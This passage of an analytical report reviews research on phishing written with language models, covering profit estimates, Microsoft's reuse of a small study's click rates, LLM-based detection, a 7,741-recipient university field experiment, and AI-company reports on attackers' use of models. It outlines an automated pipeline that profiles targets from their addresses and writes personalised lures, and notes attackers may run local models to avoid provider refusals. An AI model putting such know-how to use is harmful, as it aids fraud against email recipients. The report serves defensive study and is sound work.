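|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$24.6 |
| 2.35% | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $7.4 |
| 7.9% | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $108.8 |

(Profit per hour compared with working at the average US wage.)

The researchers conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They don't show the calculation, but the closest match is an attacker in Russia at the highest payment rate, who would make $338.6 an hour with the tool and $6.1 without it, a ratio of about 55. The tool less than doubles the profit per email. Almost all of the hourly difference comes from sending 60 emails an hour instead of two, so the attacker needs a steady supply of suitable people to write to.

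The ratio is also very sensitive to the assumptions. For the journal version, the researchers replaced the Russian wage of $5.47 with a global average of $2.25. The summary still gives a ratio of 50, but the same comparison is now $341.9 against $9.4, a ratio of about 36, and the ratio at the middle payment rate is about 80.

A bigger problem is that the model counts 30 minutes of the experts' time for every recipient, when in the experiment they wrote one email for all 24. If those 30 minutes covered the whole group, the experts would earn about $48 an hour at the middle rate and the US wage, not far below the tool's $66. With 30 recipients, they would earn more than the tool.

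Heiding and colleagues reply, in effect, that sending the same email to several people only works if they are a small group of similar people. That is probably true of an offer of research work, but a lure about a flood or a relief payment can suit thousands of people. The estimated profits therefore apply much better to spear phishing than to a mass mailing about an event.

The profits also depend on the high click rate. At the middle payment rate, the automated method earns less than a US wage if fewer than about 20% of people click. The attacker also has to build the tool first, which the researchers estimate takes 260 hours of work worth $16,120. To recover that, an attacker in a low-wage country would need to email about 9,900 people at the middle payment rate, or about 46,000 at the lowest.

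The profit model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high.

### How the figures became Microsoft's

In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) gave a click rate of 54% for "AI-automated" phishing emails, 4.5 times the 12% for "standard attempts", and wrote that automation could raise profits by up to 50 times. Because Microsoft screens five billion emails a day, a reader could easily assume it had measured these click rates in its customers' inboxes.

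The click rates in Microsoft's report almost certainly come from the 101-person experiment. They have no reference of their own, but they match the experiment exactly, down to the phrase "AI-automated", and the reference for the 50-fold claim in the same paragraph is to the 2024 paper by Heiding and colleagues. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft labels charts of its own data as coming from its security teams, but the click rates have no such label.

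The "standard attempts" were one email about a workshop, sent to about 26 people. Microsoft also left out the human experts, whose emails had the same 54% click rate. Including them would have shown that the gap had little to do with who wrote the email.

Microsoft made a stronger version of the claim in an April 2026 blog post, *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface*. The company wrote that "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when attackers use AI, against roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. That wording presents a result from university volunteers as an observation of real attacks. The post's only footnote cites the 2025 report for a different claim. The post also calls the difference a 450% increase, but 4.5 times as many clicks is a 350% increase.

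Microsoft could conceivably have measured the same two percentages later in real attacks, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, and the post describes no such measurement.

News sites also credited the figures to Microsoft. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeated all three. The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* continued "than human ones", although the human experts' emails did just as well in the experiment. The 54% figure in the paper, the Microsoft report, the blog post and the press comes from the same 101 people, though a reader could mistake these for four separate sources.

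Microsoft's 2025 report also includes the company's own data. Among the break-ins its incident response team investigated, the share that began with phishing fell from 8% to 6% between the company's 2024 and 2025 financial years, while the share that began with other social engineering rose from 8% to 10%, leaving the total at 16%. These figures show no sign of a 4.5-fold jump in success. AI may still have had an effect, since other kinds of attack may have grown equally fast and most attackers may not have used AI.

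The figures are less prominent in the 2026 edition. Microsoft's web page for the report (Microsoft, 2026) lists ten main findings and a set of key figures, none of which is a click rate or profit estimate. Microsoft says there only that phishing and similar techniques remain effective "even as AI changes their speed, scale, and personalization".

### Catching phishing with a language model

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise phishing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails, and asked how suspicious each one was on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a score of 50 or more as a detection.

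Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%). The ten it missed were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails that the researchers had taken from public collections and one of their own inboxes. It caught all the emails from the experiment's two automated groups, which it had written itself.

GPT-4o did far worse, catching only 15% of those emails and 2% of another set that Claude had written for invented people. Detection evidently depended heavily on the choice of model, at least in 2024.

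Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%. This uncertainty matters because most email is legitimate. If 100 of every 10,000 emails were phishing, which is close to an estimate that Heiding and colleagues cite, a filter like Claude would catch about 97 of them. It would also raise 99 false alarms if it flagged 1% of the legitimate emails, and almost 1,500 if it flagged 15%. The researchers defend the small number by saying that they mainly wanted to measure detection, and they accept that it limits what they can claim about general email filtering.

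The same tool and instructions produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails, so the 97.25% detection rate mostly measures how well Claude recognises one style of attack.

The journal version estimates that newer models could screen 1,000 emails for $3 to $9. Under cautious assumptions about attackers' earnings, screening would pay for itself if at least 0.7% to 2.6% of emails were phishing, depending on the model. But the calculation leaves out the effects of false alarms, such as the work of checking them or the harm from blocking an important message.

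News-timed lures could be harder for such a filter to detect. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, and that clue is missing when attackers write from a hijacked account, as they did from Iraq's foreign ministry during the Iran war. A filter that treats urgency as a warning sign could also block a real evacuation notice. The 18 legitimate emails came from the researchers' own inboxes, so they are a poor test of how often that would happen.

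## The field experiment with 7,700 university recipients

The 54% click rate came from study volunteers who had described their interests beforehand. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 university employees who had not volunteered. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails that language models had personalised and 24.2% for emails that a researcher had personalised by hand. The study tested personal details rather than news events, so its results are only indirect evidence about news-timed phishing.

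### A test that staff knew was coming

The experiment took place at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly sends its staff simulated phishing as training. The recipients included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. A week before the first phishing email, they all received a briefing with instructions to delete suspicious messages and not to click on links, even if they suspected an exercise. The briefing didn't include the dates. The phishing emails went out during working hours over two weeks. Anyone who clicked reached a page that explained the exercise and how to recognise phishing. Everyone received a closing message a week after the last phishing email.

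Staff couldn't opt out, and the researchers didn't ask for their consent. Czybik and colleagues argue that this was acceptable because the training was compulsory and the university would have sent generic phishing anyway. Data protection officers at both institutions approved the research, the university's administration and security officer reviewed the design, and its elected staff council approved the training. Neither institution has an American-style ethics board. The researchers recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could be punished for clicking. They read every email before it went out and removed four with inappropriate content. They share their code only with official security institutions and academic collaborators.

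### From an address to an email

The researchers first collected staff addresses from public pages, as an outside attacker might. They found public information linked to 4,010 of the 7,741 addresses, or 51.8%. The other 3,731 people could only receive generic phishing.

To personalise an email, an automated pipeline searched the web for the recipient's address and downloaded the top five results. One language model picked out the text about the recipient, and another turned it into a profile with details such as name, interests and affiliations. A third chose the most suitable of a dozen invented senders, such as a conference organiser, and a specially trained version of that model wrote the email. Most of the emails were about university matters, including conference invitations, seminars and proposals to work together.

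The pipeline used small, open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families, which anyone can download. The researchers ran them on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because they assumed an attacker would avoid online services, where the provider could notice or refuse the requests. Small open models often produced poorly structured emails, so the team still relied on a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to generate invented examples for training the model that wrote the emails.

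For comparison, a senior security researcher personalised emails to 100 randomly chosen people by hand. The researcher had the same information and the same invented senders as the models, and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each person, or 11 hours and 40 minutes in total.

The researchers also used two generic emails. GPT-4o drafted three candidates for the first, and the researchers chose the one inviting recipients to take a survey about the university's internal communications. The second was a human-written request to change a password for Nextcloud, the university's file-sharing service.

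| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 17–34% |
| Generic, model-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0–4.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.3–5.1% |

(Click rates are shares of delivered emails, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals worked out from the counts.)

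The first row shows 10.4% instead of the paper's 10.0% because the paper divides that row's 330 clicks by the number of emails sent, but divides the clicks in the other rows by the number delivered.

The researcher who wrote by hand clearly beat the models, but the advantage could be anywhere from about 5 to 22 percentage points. One person wrote all 100 emails, and another expert might have done much better or worse.

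### A gain of 2.74, 2.6 or 1.8

The paper reports that personalisation raised the click rate 2.74-fold, but that figure includes emails personalised by hand. The two personalised groups together clicked on 354 of 3,276 delivered emails, or 10.8%, which is 2.74 times the generic rate. The automatically personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%, only about 2.6 times the generic rate of 3.9%. Czybik and colleagues nevertheless present 2.74 as the gain an attacker could get from the automated pipeline alone.

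*AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives the gain as 2.4-fold. It doesn't show a calculation, but 10.0% is 2.4 times the 4.1% for the human-written generic email. The announcement also describes the personalised emails as three times as effective.

All these figures probably overstate the gain, because they compare different kinds of people. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, but 85% of those who got a generic one had none. People with no online trace may read their university email less often, and some of their accounts may be unused.

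The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 who received one, 32 clicked, or 5.9%. The click rate for the models' personalised emails was 1.8 times as high, with a likely range of about 1.2 to 2.5. So personalisation probably came closer to doubling the click rate than to tripling it.

Even that gain may not be due entirely to personal details, because the emails also differed in topic. Some academics might prefer a conference invitation to a survey about internal communications, even if the invitation didn't mention their work. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of topics and senders may have affected the results. A cleaner test would be to send the same invitation with and without the personal details.

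### More information, fewer clicks

The researchers divided the people with public information into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the model had written. They expected longer profiles to produce more convincing emails, but people with the longest profiles were about half as likely to click as the others.

| Profile | Personalised by models | Generic, both versions |
|---|---|---|
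| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

For people with long profiles, personalisation added less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from people whose profiles contained relatively little information.

Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased more when they had more material, so fewer concrete details reached the emails. Their evidence is thin. In the median case, 17% of a long profile reappeared in the email, compared with 18% of a short or medium one. But 17% of a long profile is more text than 18% of a short one, so emails to people with long profiles may well have contained more personal details.

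Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are senior academics who get so many unsolicited conference invitations that they ignore them all. They didn't seem more cautious in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as anyone else, although the generic groups were small.

Longer profiles could also contain more mistakes. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes mixed up people with similar names, but they don't report how often. Maroni (2026), in *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, gives an idea of how hard this step is. Maroni's system also started from nothing but an email address, and when it had to choose between possible names for the owner, it was right only 51% of the time. In a small trial, 8 of 28 students clicked on its personalised emails, while 1 of 27 clicked on a generic one. Two of the 28 wrote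 back to point out mistakes, one about a name and the other about an interest. (The two groups of students weren't comparable, because only the first had volunteered.)

### Why the model's generic email did no better

The model-written generic email had a click rate of 3.7% and the human-written one 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This isn't very surprising, because a request to change a password needs only a few sentences and the university already had a fluent one. A model couldn't improve that request much, and it couldn't give staff a strong reason to answer a survey about internal communications.

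The comparison covers only one email of each kind, and the two emails had different pretexts. The model may have written better prose for a weaker pretext. The human-written email closely resembled ones the university had used in earlier training, so some staff may have recognised it. The result is good evidence that using a model doesn't automatically raise the click rate, but it can't show that models and people write equally good generic phishing.

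Two of the university's earlier password emails, both from 2024, had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff may have become better at spotting generic phishing since then, but they also mention holidays and inactive accounts. Inactive accounts seem the better explanation, because recipients with public information clicked on the new generic emails 5.9% of the time, which is between the two 2024 rates.

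A generic email with the right subject can get a far higher click rate than any of these. heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* describes a large study of phishing training in which the most effective lures had click rates of up to 30%. Emails about supposed changes to holiday entitlements worked particularly well. The 30% rate is about three times that of the model-personalised emails in Braunschweig, though the two workforces may differ in many ways.

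### The cost of an extra click

At the paper's rates, an attacker who emailed 10,000 people with public information would get 390 clicks from a generic email and 1,000 from personalised ones. Personalising the emails at $0.03 each would cost $300, or about 49 cents for each of the 610 extra clicks.

The figure of three cents per email comes from a total of about $120 for 4,010 emails. Web searches cost $20, and renting a graphics processor for 50.5 hours would cost about $100. But the paper also gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, or about 4.5 cents each, and doesn't explain the difference. At 4.5 cents per email, each extra click would cost 74 cents.

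The fairer comparison, 10.4% against 5.9%, gives only about 450 extra clicks per 10,000 delivered emails. They would cost between 66 cents and $1 each, depending on which of the two prices is right. All these estimates leave out domains, servers and the work of building the pipeline. If public information exists for about half of staff, as in Braunschweig, the attacker would also need more than 19,000 addresses to find 10,000 suitable people.

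Personalisation has become very cheap, and these additions wouldn't change that. At the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues used, the security researcher's seven minutes per email would cost about $4. Each extra click would then cost about $20, even though the handwritten emails worked much better. Writing to all 10,000 people by hand would take almost 1,170 hours.

The pipeline needed about 45 seconds per email, so 10,000 emails would take one processor five days. That is too slow for a false evacuation notice, but several processors could share the work. Almost 60% of the time went into reading web pages and building profiles, which doesn't depend on the email's topic. The experiment doesn't show whether people would click more often on a flood notice that mentioned their job.

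### Why 10% and not 54%

The biggest difference from the 101-person experiment is probably the audience, since the staff in Braunschweig had regular phishing training and a recent warning not to click. Recruited volunteers also clicked often in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study by Heiding and others with 112 participants, where even the control emails had click rates of 19% to 28%.

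The control groups allow a rough estimate of how much the audience mattered. The click rate for generic emails was 3.9% in Braunschweig, about a third of the 12% in the 101-person experiment. The same proportional drop would have taken the automated emails from 54% to about 18%. Their actual rate was 10%, so something else may have reduced it further. However, the estimate is imprecise because the 12% rests on only three clicks.

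One possible reason is that the small models in Braunschweig were much less capable than the ones Heiding and colleagues used. The Braunschweig pipeline also had to work from an address alone, without sign-up details.

For an attack on an ordinary workplace, 10% is the more useful estimate of the click rate. The sample for the automated emails was over 100 times as large, and the recipients hadn't chosen to take part. The figure still comes from just one university, and staff who haven't been warned would probably click more.

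### Earlier trials in real workplaces

Before the Braunschweig experiment, researchers had run several large trials of phishing written by language models, most of which sent the same text to many people. Czybik and colleagues list one by Weinz and others with 36,699 recipients and one by Sniegowski with 23,743. In the trial by Weinz and others, click rates passed 30% at some smaller companies.

*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines lateral phishing, in which an attacker writes from a hijacked account inside the organisation. The study covered about 9,000 employees of a large public university. In October 2023, staff received human-written emails that seemed to come from a supervisor or the human resources department. In November, they received emails written by GPT-4. Unlike the Braunschweig team, these researchers also counted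 how many people entered information on the linked page.

| Email | Clicked | Entered information |
|---|---|---|
| Human: a supervisor asks for photos | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4: a supervisor asks for holiday party ideas | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Human: an urgent request from human resources | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4: new dining options | 4.0% | 0.2% |

Overall, 7.3% of people entered information after a human-written email and 6.8% after one written by GPT-4. Bethany and colleagues concluded that the two kinds had a similar effect. This is weak evidence about whether people or GPT-4 write better phishing emails, because the emails had different subjects. An urgent message from human resources would probably get more people to enter information than one about a new menu, whoever wrote it. Staff had also been through the October test before GPT-4's emails arrived.

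*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, a revised version of the study, reports that model-written emails did significantly better than human-written ones in a "timely" scenario, which drew on current events and the university's circumstances. That scenario is closer to news-timed phishing than anything in the Braunschweig experiment.

The table also shows that clicks can be misleading. The human-written supervisor email got far more clicks than the GPT-4 version, but fewer people entered any information. Across the four emails, between 5% and 45% of those who clicked also entered information. If the same range applied to the 610 extra clicks in the example above, the attacker would get about 30 to 275 extra passwords for $300. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that reached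 a similar conclusion. It recommends that organisations measure leaked passwords and how often staff report phishing, as well as clicks.

### Is the result a lower bound?

Czybik and colleagues regard their click rates as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because they used small models and their recipients had received training and a warning. In a small trial with people who had agreed to take part, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

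Better models might well raise the click rate, but the evidence is mixed. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis on simulated phishing at a professional services firm, found no significant difference between GPT-4o and its smaller, cheaper version, GPT-4o-mini. Both models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, which none of these trials tested.

The 24.2% for emails personalised by hand shows only what one person could do in seven minutes per email. A more advanced model could beat it by reading more pages or noticing better opportunities, so the researchers are wrong to treat it as an upper bound for such models.

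The warning to staff probably lowered the click rates, as the researchers argue, but it didn't necessarily lower the benefit of personalisation. If it made people suspicious of password resets but not of conference invitations, it would have exaggerated the difference between generic and personalised emails. BIFOLD's suggestion that the true effect is larger is therefore more plausible for the click rates than for the ratio between them.

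Czybik and colleagues also caution against applying the figures to other institutions. University staff often publish their work and contact details, and they're used to hearing from strangers about conferences. A company's employees might leave less information online and have less reason to trust such an email.

### Defences

The university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on the attacks. They had arranged for their emails to bypass it during the experiment. Sender names would have helped detect the attacks, because the campaign reused the same few, but an attacker can change them. The researchers don't report testing a language model as a filter, though one model, Claude, had worked well as one in the 101-person study.

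Because filters can miss so much, Czybik and colleagues focus mainly on limiting the damage after somebody clicks. They recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, giving each account only the access it needs, and dividing networks so an intruder can't move freely between systems. These measures work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email, and whatever event it mentioned.

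They also recommend that awareness training cover personalised phishing, though this may not help much. In the study that heise online describes, trained staff did only 1.7 percentage points better than untrained staff, and more than half of those shown training material after a mistake closed it within ten seconds.

Their final recommendation is to publish less personal information, although they accept that universities and public bodies can't hide everyone's name and role. Removing all of someone's information would stop this kind of pipeline from personalising an email to them, but removing only some might not help, because recipients with short profiles clicked twice as often as those with long ones.

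## Whether personal or topical detail makes a lure more believable

The low click rate among people with long profiles in Braunschweig suggested that more personal detail doesn't always help an attacker. Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at which personal details make a message believable. Neither measured what a news event adds, so the evidence on topical lures comes mostly from exercises where organisations tried different themes on their own staff or students.

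### Four levels of workplace detail

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the United States. Each participant entered their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for that person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

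| Level | Details given to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, the rating rose by 2.40 points per level, a small change on a 100-point scale. The odds of saying one would click rose by 28% per level. Odds are the number of people who say they would click divided by the number who say they wouldn't. If 32 people in 100 say they would click, the odds are 32/68, or 0.47. Raising that by 28% gives 0.60, which corresponds to about 38 people in 100, six more than before.

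Three such steps would raise the number from 32 people to about 50, yet only 43% chose to click at the highest level. The figures differ because the 28% is an estimate of how much one participant's odds change, which is usually more than the group's average changes. The percentages in the table are easier to interpret.

For clicks, only Level 4 differed clearly from Level 1, and mentioning the coworker may be the reason. At Level 4, 300 of the 358 emails came from a named person who mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would click on 47.3% of them. Based on the published percentages, they said they would click on only about 12 of the other 58, or 21%, which is lower than at Level 1. This is weak evidence, because the sample of 58 is small and GPT-4o chose the senders itself, but it suggests that extra facts don't help much unless the model builds a plausible message around them.

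More detail also made people less likely to report the email, with reports falling from about 25% of all responses at Level 1 to 16% at Level 4. This could matter for a fast-moving lure because organisations often depend on early reports to warn everyone else.

Participants explained in writing what had convinced them or put them off. They mentioned personal relevance 329 times, and a third of those comments gave it as a reason for doubt. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans, but that person's job didn't involve any. Another referred to an events coordination team that the employer didn't have. Some emails were too vague, such as one that gave hardly any details about the conference it mentioned.

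An email with accurate details could also arrive through the wrong channel. One participant would have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams, and another would have expected a phone call. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative. Requests to confirm a password also put many people off, even in emails that looked professional. Comments on urgency were almost evenly split, with 43 in favour and 39 against, so the deadline in a news-timed lure may put off nearly as many readers as it persuades.

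These mismatches occurred even though the participants had supplied the facts themselves. An attacker who collects facts from the web would probably get more of them wrong. The percentages don't predict real clicks, because people knew the emails were fake and had nothing to lose by choosing the link.

### Emails built from Instagram posts

For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected up to 20 posts from each of 200 randomly chosen public Instagram profiles. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, used the posts to write 17,916 personalized phishing emails, which the researchers did not send. Each email combined a type of attack, such as impersonation, with a type of context: location, relationships, interests, mood or events. Ten to 15 posts per person provided most of the useful information, and each email cost less than a cent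 to generate.

The researchers compared these generated emails with 3,937 real ones that people had reported to APWG. They used three language models to label each email for certain features, and the labels matched human judgments almost 98% of the time on a sample. The labels showed personal details in 75% to 92% of the generated emails, depending on the model that wrote them, but in only 8.6% of the real ones. The sender was labeled credible in 57% to 88% of the generated emails and 15.4% of the real ones.

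The real emails were a weak comparison, much like the workshop invitation in the 101-person experiment. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had selected them as spear phishing, which they defined as targeted and personalised, but their judges found hardly any personal details in them. Most were probably closer to mass mailings. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how the models' emails would compare with those of a person who had researched the target.

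The researchers also asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Half saw generated phishing and half saw real phishing, and both groups saw genuine emails. The generated phishing scored 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. In the group that saw generated phishing, the genuine emails scored 3.11, so they looked slightly more suspicious than the phishing. This may be partly because the genuine emails came from the archives of Enron, a collapsed energy company, and old office emails can look odd to people who never worked there.

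A bigger limitation is that the readers weren't the targets. One generated email wished a woman named Barbara a happy birthday, and a stranger can't tell whether it is her birthday. The emails typically mentioned 17 to 50 people, places and other named things. Only one or two came from the target's profile, and the models had invented most of the rest. Barbara might notice that she had never heard of the sender's organisation, much as the survey participant noticed the lesson plans. The ratings show that the emails looked plausible to strangers, who are easier to fool than the targets.

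The study doesn't isolate the effect of news. Its "events" include birthdays and holidays as well as public events, and the ratings compared types of attack rather than types of context. It does identify a trade-off for an attacker in a hurry. The posts covered a whole year, but an attacker who wanted to mention a recent event would use only the last week or two of posts, and so would have less material.

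### Festivals, valentines and a free Dropbox upgrade

Three sets of phishing exercises allow a rough comparison of topical and ordinary themes. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on thousands of staff in Italy. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (Diaz, Sherman and Joshi, 2018) covers phishing emails sent to 1,350 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) reports on exercises at NIST, including two that each went to about 5,000 people.

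| Place | Theme | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Deadline for the hospital's own online training | 55% |
| Hospital | Quarantined email about pay scales | 7% |
| Hospital | Dropbox upgrade as thanks for work during COVID-19 | 3% |
| University | $100 prize linked to the campus festival | 78% |
| University | PayPal bill | 45% |
| University | Account check after a phishing attack about the festival | 42% |
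| NIST | Valentine's Day card | 11.0% |
| NIST | Check on a possibly compromised security token | 8.7% |

The hospital's training email did unusually well, at 55%. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* gives a median click rate of 16.7% for 2.9 million simulated emails at six hospitals. The training email was tailored to the hospital, not to any individual, and it probably worked on so many people because the training was real and some staff still had to do it. But the gap between its 55% and the pay-scale email's 7% exaggerates the value of the theme, because the pay-scale email was a clumsy machine translation that asked for a password and would probably have done badly with any theme.

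The Dropbox offer is the only pandemic-themed test in the three sets, and it failed almost completely. Everyone at the hospital was living through the pandemic, but free online storage had little to do with it. Other things could also explain the 3%. The text was an image, many staff had already received advice after clicking in earlier rounds, and the hospital had a better spam filter by then. Rizzoni and colleagues give two dates for the test, April and September 2020, so it isn't clear how far into the pandemic it took place.

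At the university, the $100 may have attracted more students than the festival did. The account check is a better test of timing. It told students to confirm their identity because of a recent phishing attack, meaning the fake prize email. The events board, the IT department and campus police had all issued real alerts about that email, so the story was current and true. Yet the account check did no better than the PayPal bill, perhaps because the alerts had made students cautious.

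At NIST, the Valentine's card arrived more than three weeks before Valentine's Day and had almost nothing to do with anyone's work, yet it got slightly more clicks than the security check. Emails that suited one department had much higher click rates. A fake invoice had a rate of 20.5% in a department that was on alert after a real unpaid bill. A safety notice in the director's name and a warning about forbidden websites had rates of 44% and 49%, but the published table seems to have mixed up the two groups, so it isn't clear which email had which rate. Each of these three emails went to only about 70 people.

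Steves and colleagues rated how well each email's story suited its audience. The three emails they rated high had click rates of 20% to 49%, while the other four, including the Valentine's card, had rates of 8% to 12%. This supports the idea behind the NIST scale, but it isn't an independent test, because the researchers used the same click rates to set some of the scale's boundaries.

Personal details don't necessarily make up for a dull theme. In a year of workplace exercises described in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the success rate was 2.7% for a personalised warning about a policy breach and 3.6% for an impersonal notice about a change to the VPN service.

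Studies of how people judge emails give mixed results on whether mentioning a well-known event makes a lure more believable. *Deceit and Deception*, a user study of phishing, lists a connection to well-publicised events among the things that strengthen a message's story, but calls this a loose characterisation. Williams and Polage (2018), in *How persuasive is phishing email?*, asked people to judge 20 emails, some of which mentioned the Rio Olympics. They report that authentic design and the type of persuasion significantly affected judgements, but don't list the Olympics among the significant factors.

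Most recipients didn't have to do anything about the Olympics, Valentine's Day or the Dropbox offer. Staff did have to complete the hospital's training, and the NIST department did have to deal with unpaid bills. News may therefore help a lure most when it creates a task for the reader, as a flood does. This reading is tentative because the emails in these exercises differed in much more than their connection to an event.

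### Whether news replaces personal detail

News may make personal detail unnecessary, in which case adding the recipient's job title to the flood notice would achieve nothing. Personal detail could even backfire, because people expect an evacuation notice to be impersonal and would find it strange if one mentioned their current project. Each extra fact also gives the attacker another chance to make a mistake.

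Personal and topical detail may also work better together. Most news doesn't affect most readers directly, but a personal detail can connect it to them. For example, a manager whose office was in a storm's path might well open an email about damage to that building.

Connecting a news event to the recipient doesn't always take a language model. An attacker can put the name of each office into a template, as fraudsters did with countries and currencies during the pandemic. A model would be more useful if the connection depended on each person's job, so that a storm meant repairs for the building manager and late wages for the payroll clerk. The attacker could also build profiles of the recipients in advance and add the details of the storm when it came.

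In August 2024, the security team at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) tested employees with a phishing email that tied a frightening topic to their workplace. Its subject was "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus", and according to Lookout Santa Cruz, it said an employee had caught the virus on a visit to South Africa. UCSC's *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024) stated the same day that there were no cases. The university doesn't seem to have published a click rate, and everyone apparently received the same story, so the test can't show whether personal details would have made the email more believable.

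No published experiment appears to have tested news and personal detail separately and together. Bethany and colleagues came closest with their "timely" scenario, but they compared model-written emails with human-written ones, not topical emails with personal ones.

A suitable experiment would divide people at random into four groups. One would receive an ordinary email, one an email about a current event, one an ordinary email with personal details, and one an email that linked the event to the recipient. The sender, the request and the length would have to stay the same, and one model would write all four versions. Suppose the first three groups had these click rates:

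| | No personal details | Personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary theme | 4% | 10% |
| News theme | 20% | ? |

If personal details add nothing to a news lure, the click rate for lures with both will be about 20%. If they add the same six points as before, it will be 26%. If they multiply clicks by 2.5 whatever the theme, it will be 50%. With these numbers, reliably detecting that the six-point gain had disappeared would take about 1,000 people in each of four groups. The total of 4,000 is almost exactly the number in Braunschweig who had public information.

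The researchers should also count how many people enter their passwords and how many report the message. They should repeat the test on new people a week later, because personal details might add nothing on the day of the event but become useful as the news fades.

Choosing the event would be the hardest part. A fake evacuation notice during a real flood could put people in danger or teach them to ignore the genuine one. Hughey (2024) told staff in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* that the Ebola test had caused "unnecessary concern", even though there was no real emergency. The Italian hospital had to abandon one round of its exercise after unions complained about a fake Christmas bonus. Researchers would probably have to use a milder event, such as a rail strike, but people may react quite differently to a strike than to a flood.

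## What AI companies and security firms have seen attackers do

Companies that run language models have some evidence of how attackers use them, because they can examine the accounts of users they suspect. Experiments can show only what the models could do for an attacker. OpenAI has published such evidence since February 2024, and other companies now do too. In the published cases, attackers mostly used the models for research, translation and code, and very few of the cases involved a news event.

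Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, describes how attackers used the company's Gemini models in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers Claude up to August 2026. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), from a threat intelligence firm, brings together other researchers' findings on Iran. These are the cases closest to phishing (names such as UNC6418 and GTG-20006 are the companies' own labels):

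| Case | Reported by | Use of AI | Effect on real people | News event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418, origin unknown | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Looked for account details and email addresses | The group soon phished those accounts | Campaign focused on Ukraine, but no lure described |
| APT42, Iran | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Found addresses, invented personas, translated | Not reported | None reported |
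| UNC2970, North Korea | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Researched defence companies, jobs and salaries | Not reported | None reported |
| Chinese-speaking users | OpenAI | Wrote phishing emails in several languages | Some targets probably received them | None reported |
| "Silver Lining Playbook", probably China | OpenAI | Wrote invitations to US officials and analysts | Unknown | None reported |
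| "Date Bait", probably Cambodia | OpenAI | Wrote adverts, chatted with victims, translated | Probably hundreds of victims a month | None |
| GTG-20006, Russia | Anthropic | Registered domains, sent phishing emails, watched for victims | Mail stolen from at least eight organisations | None reported |
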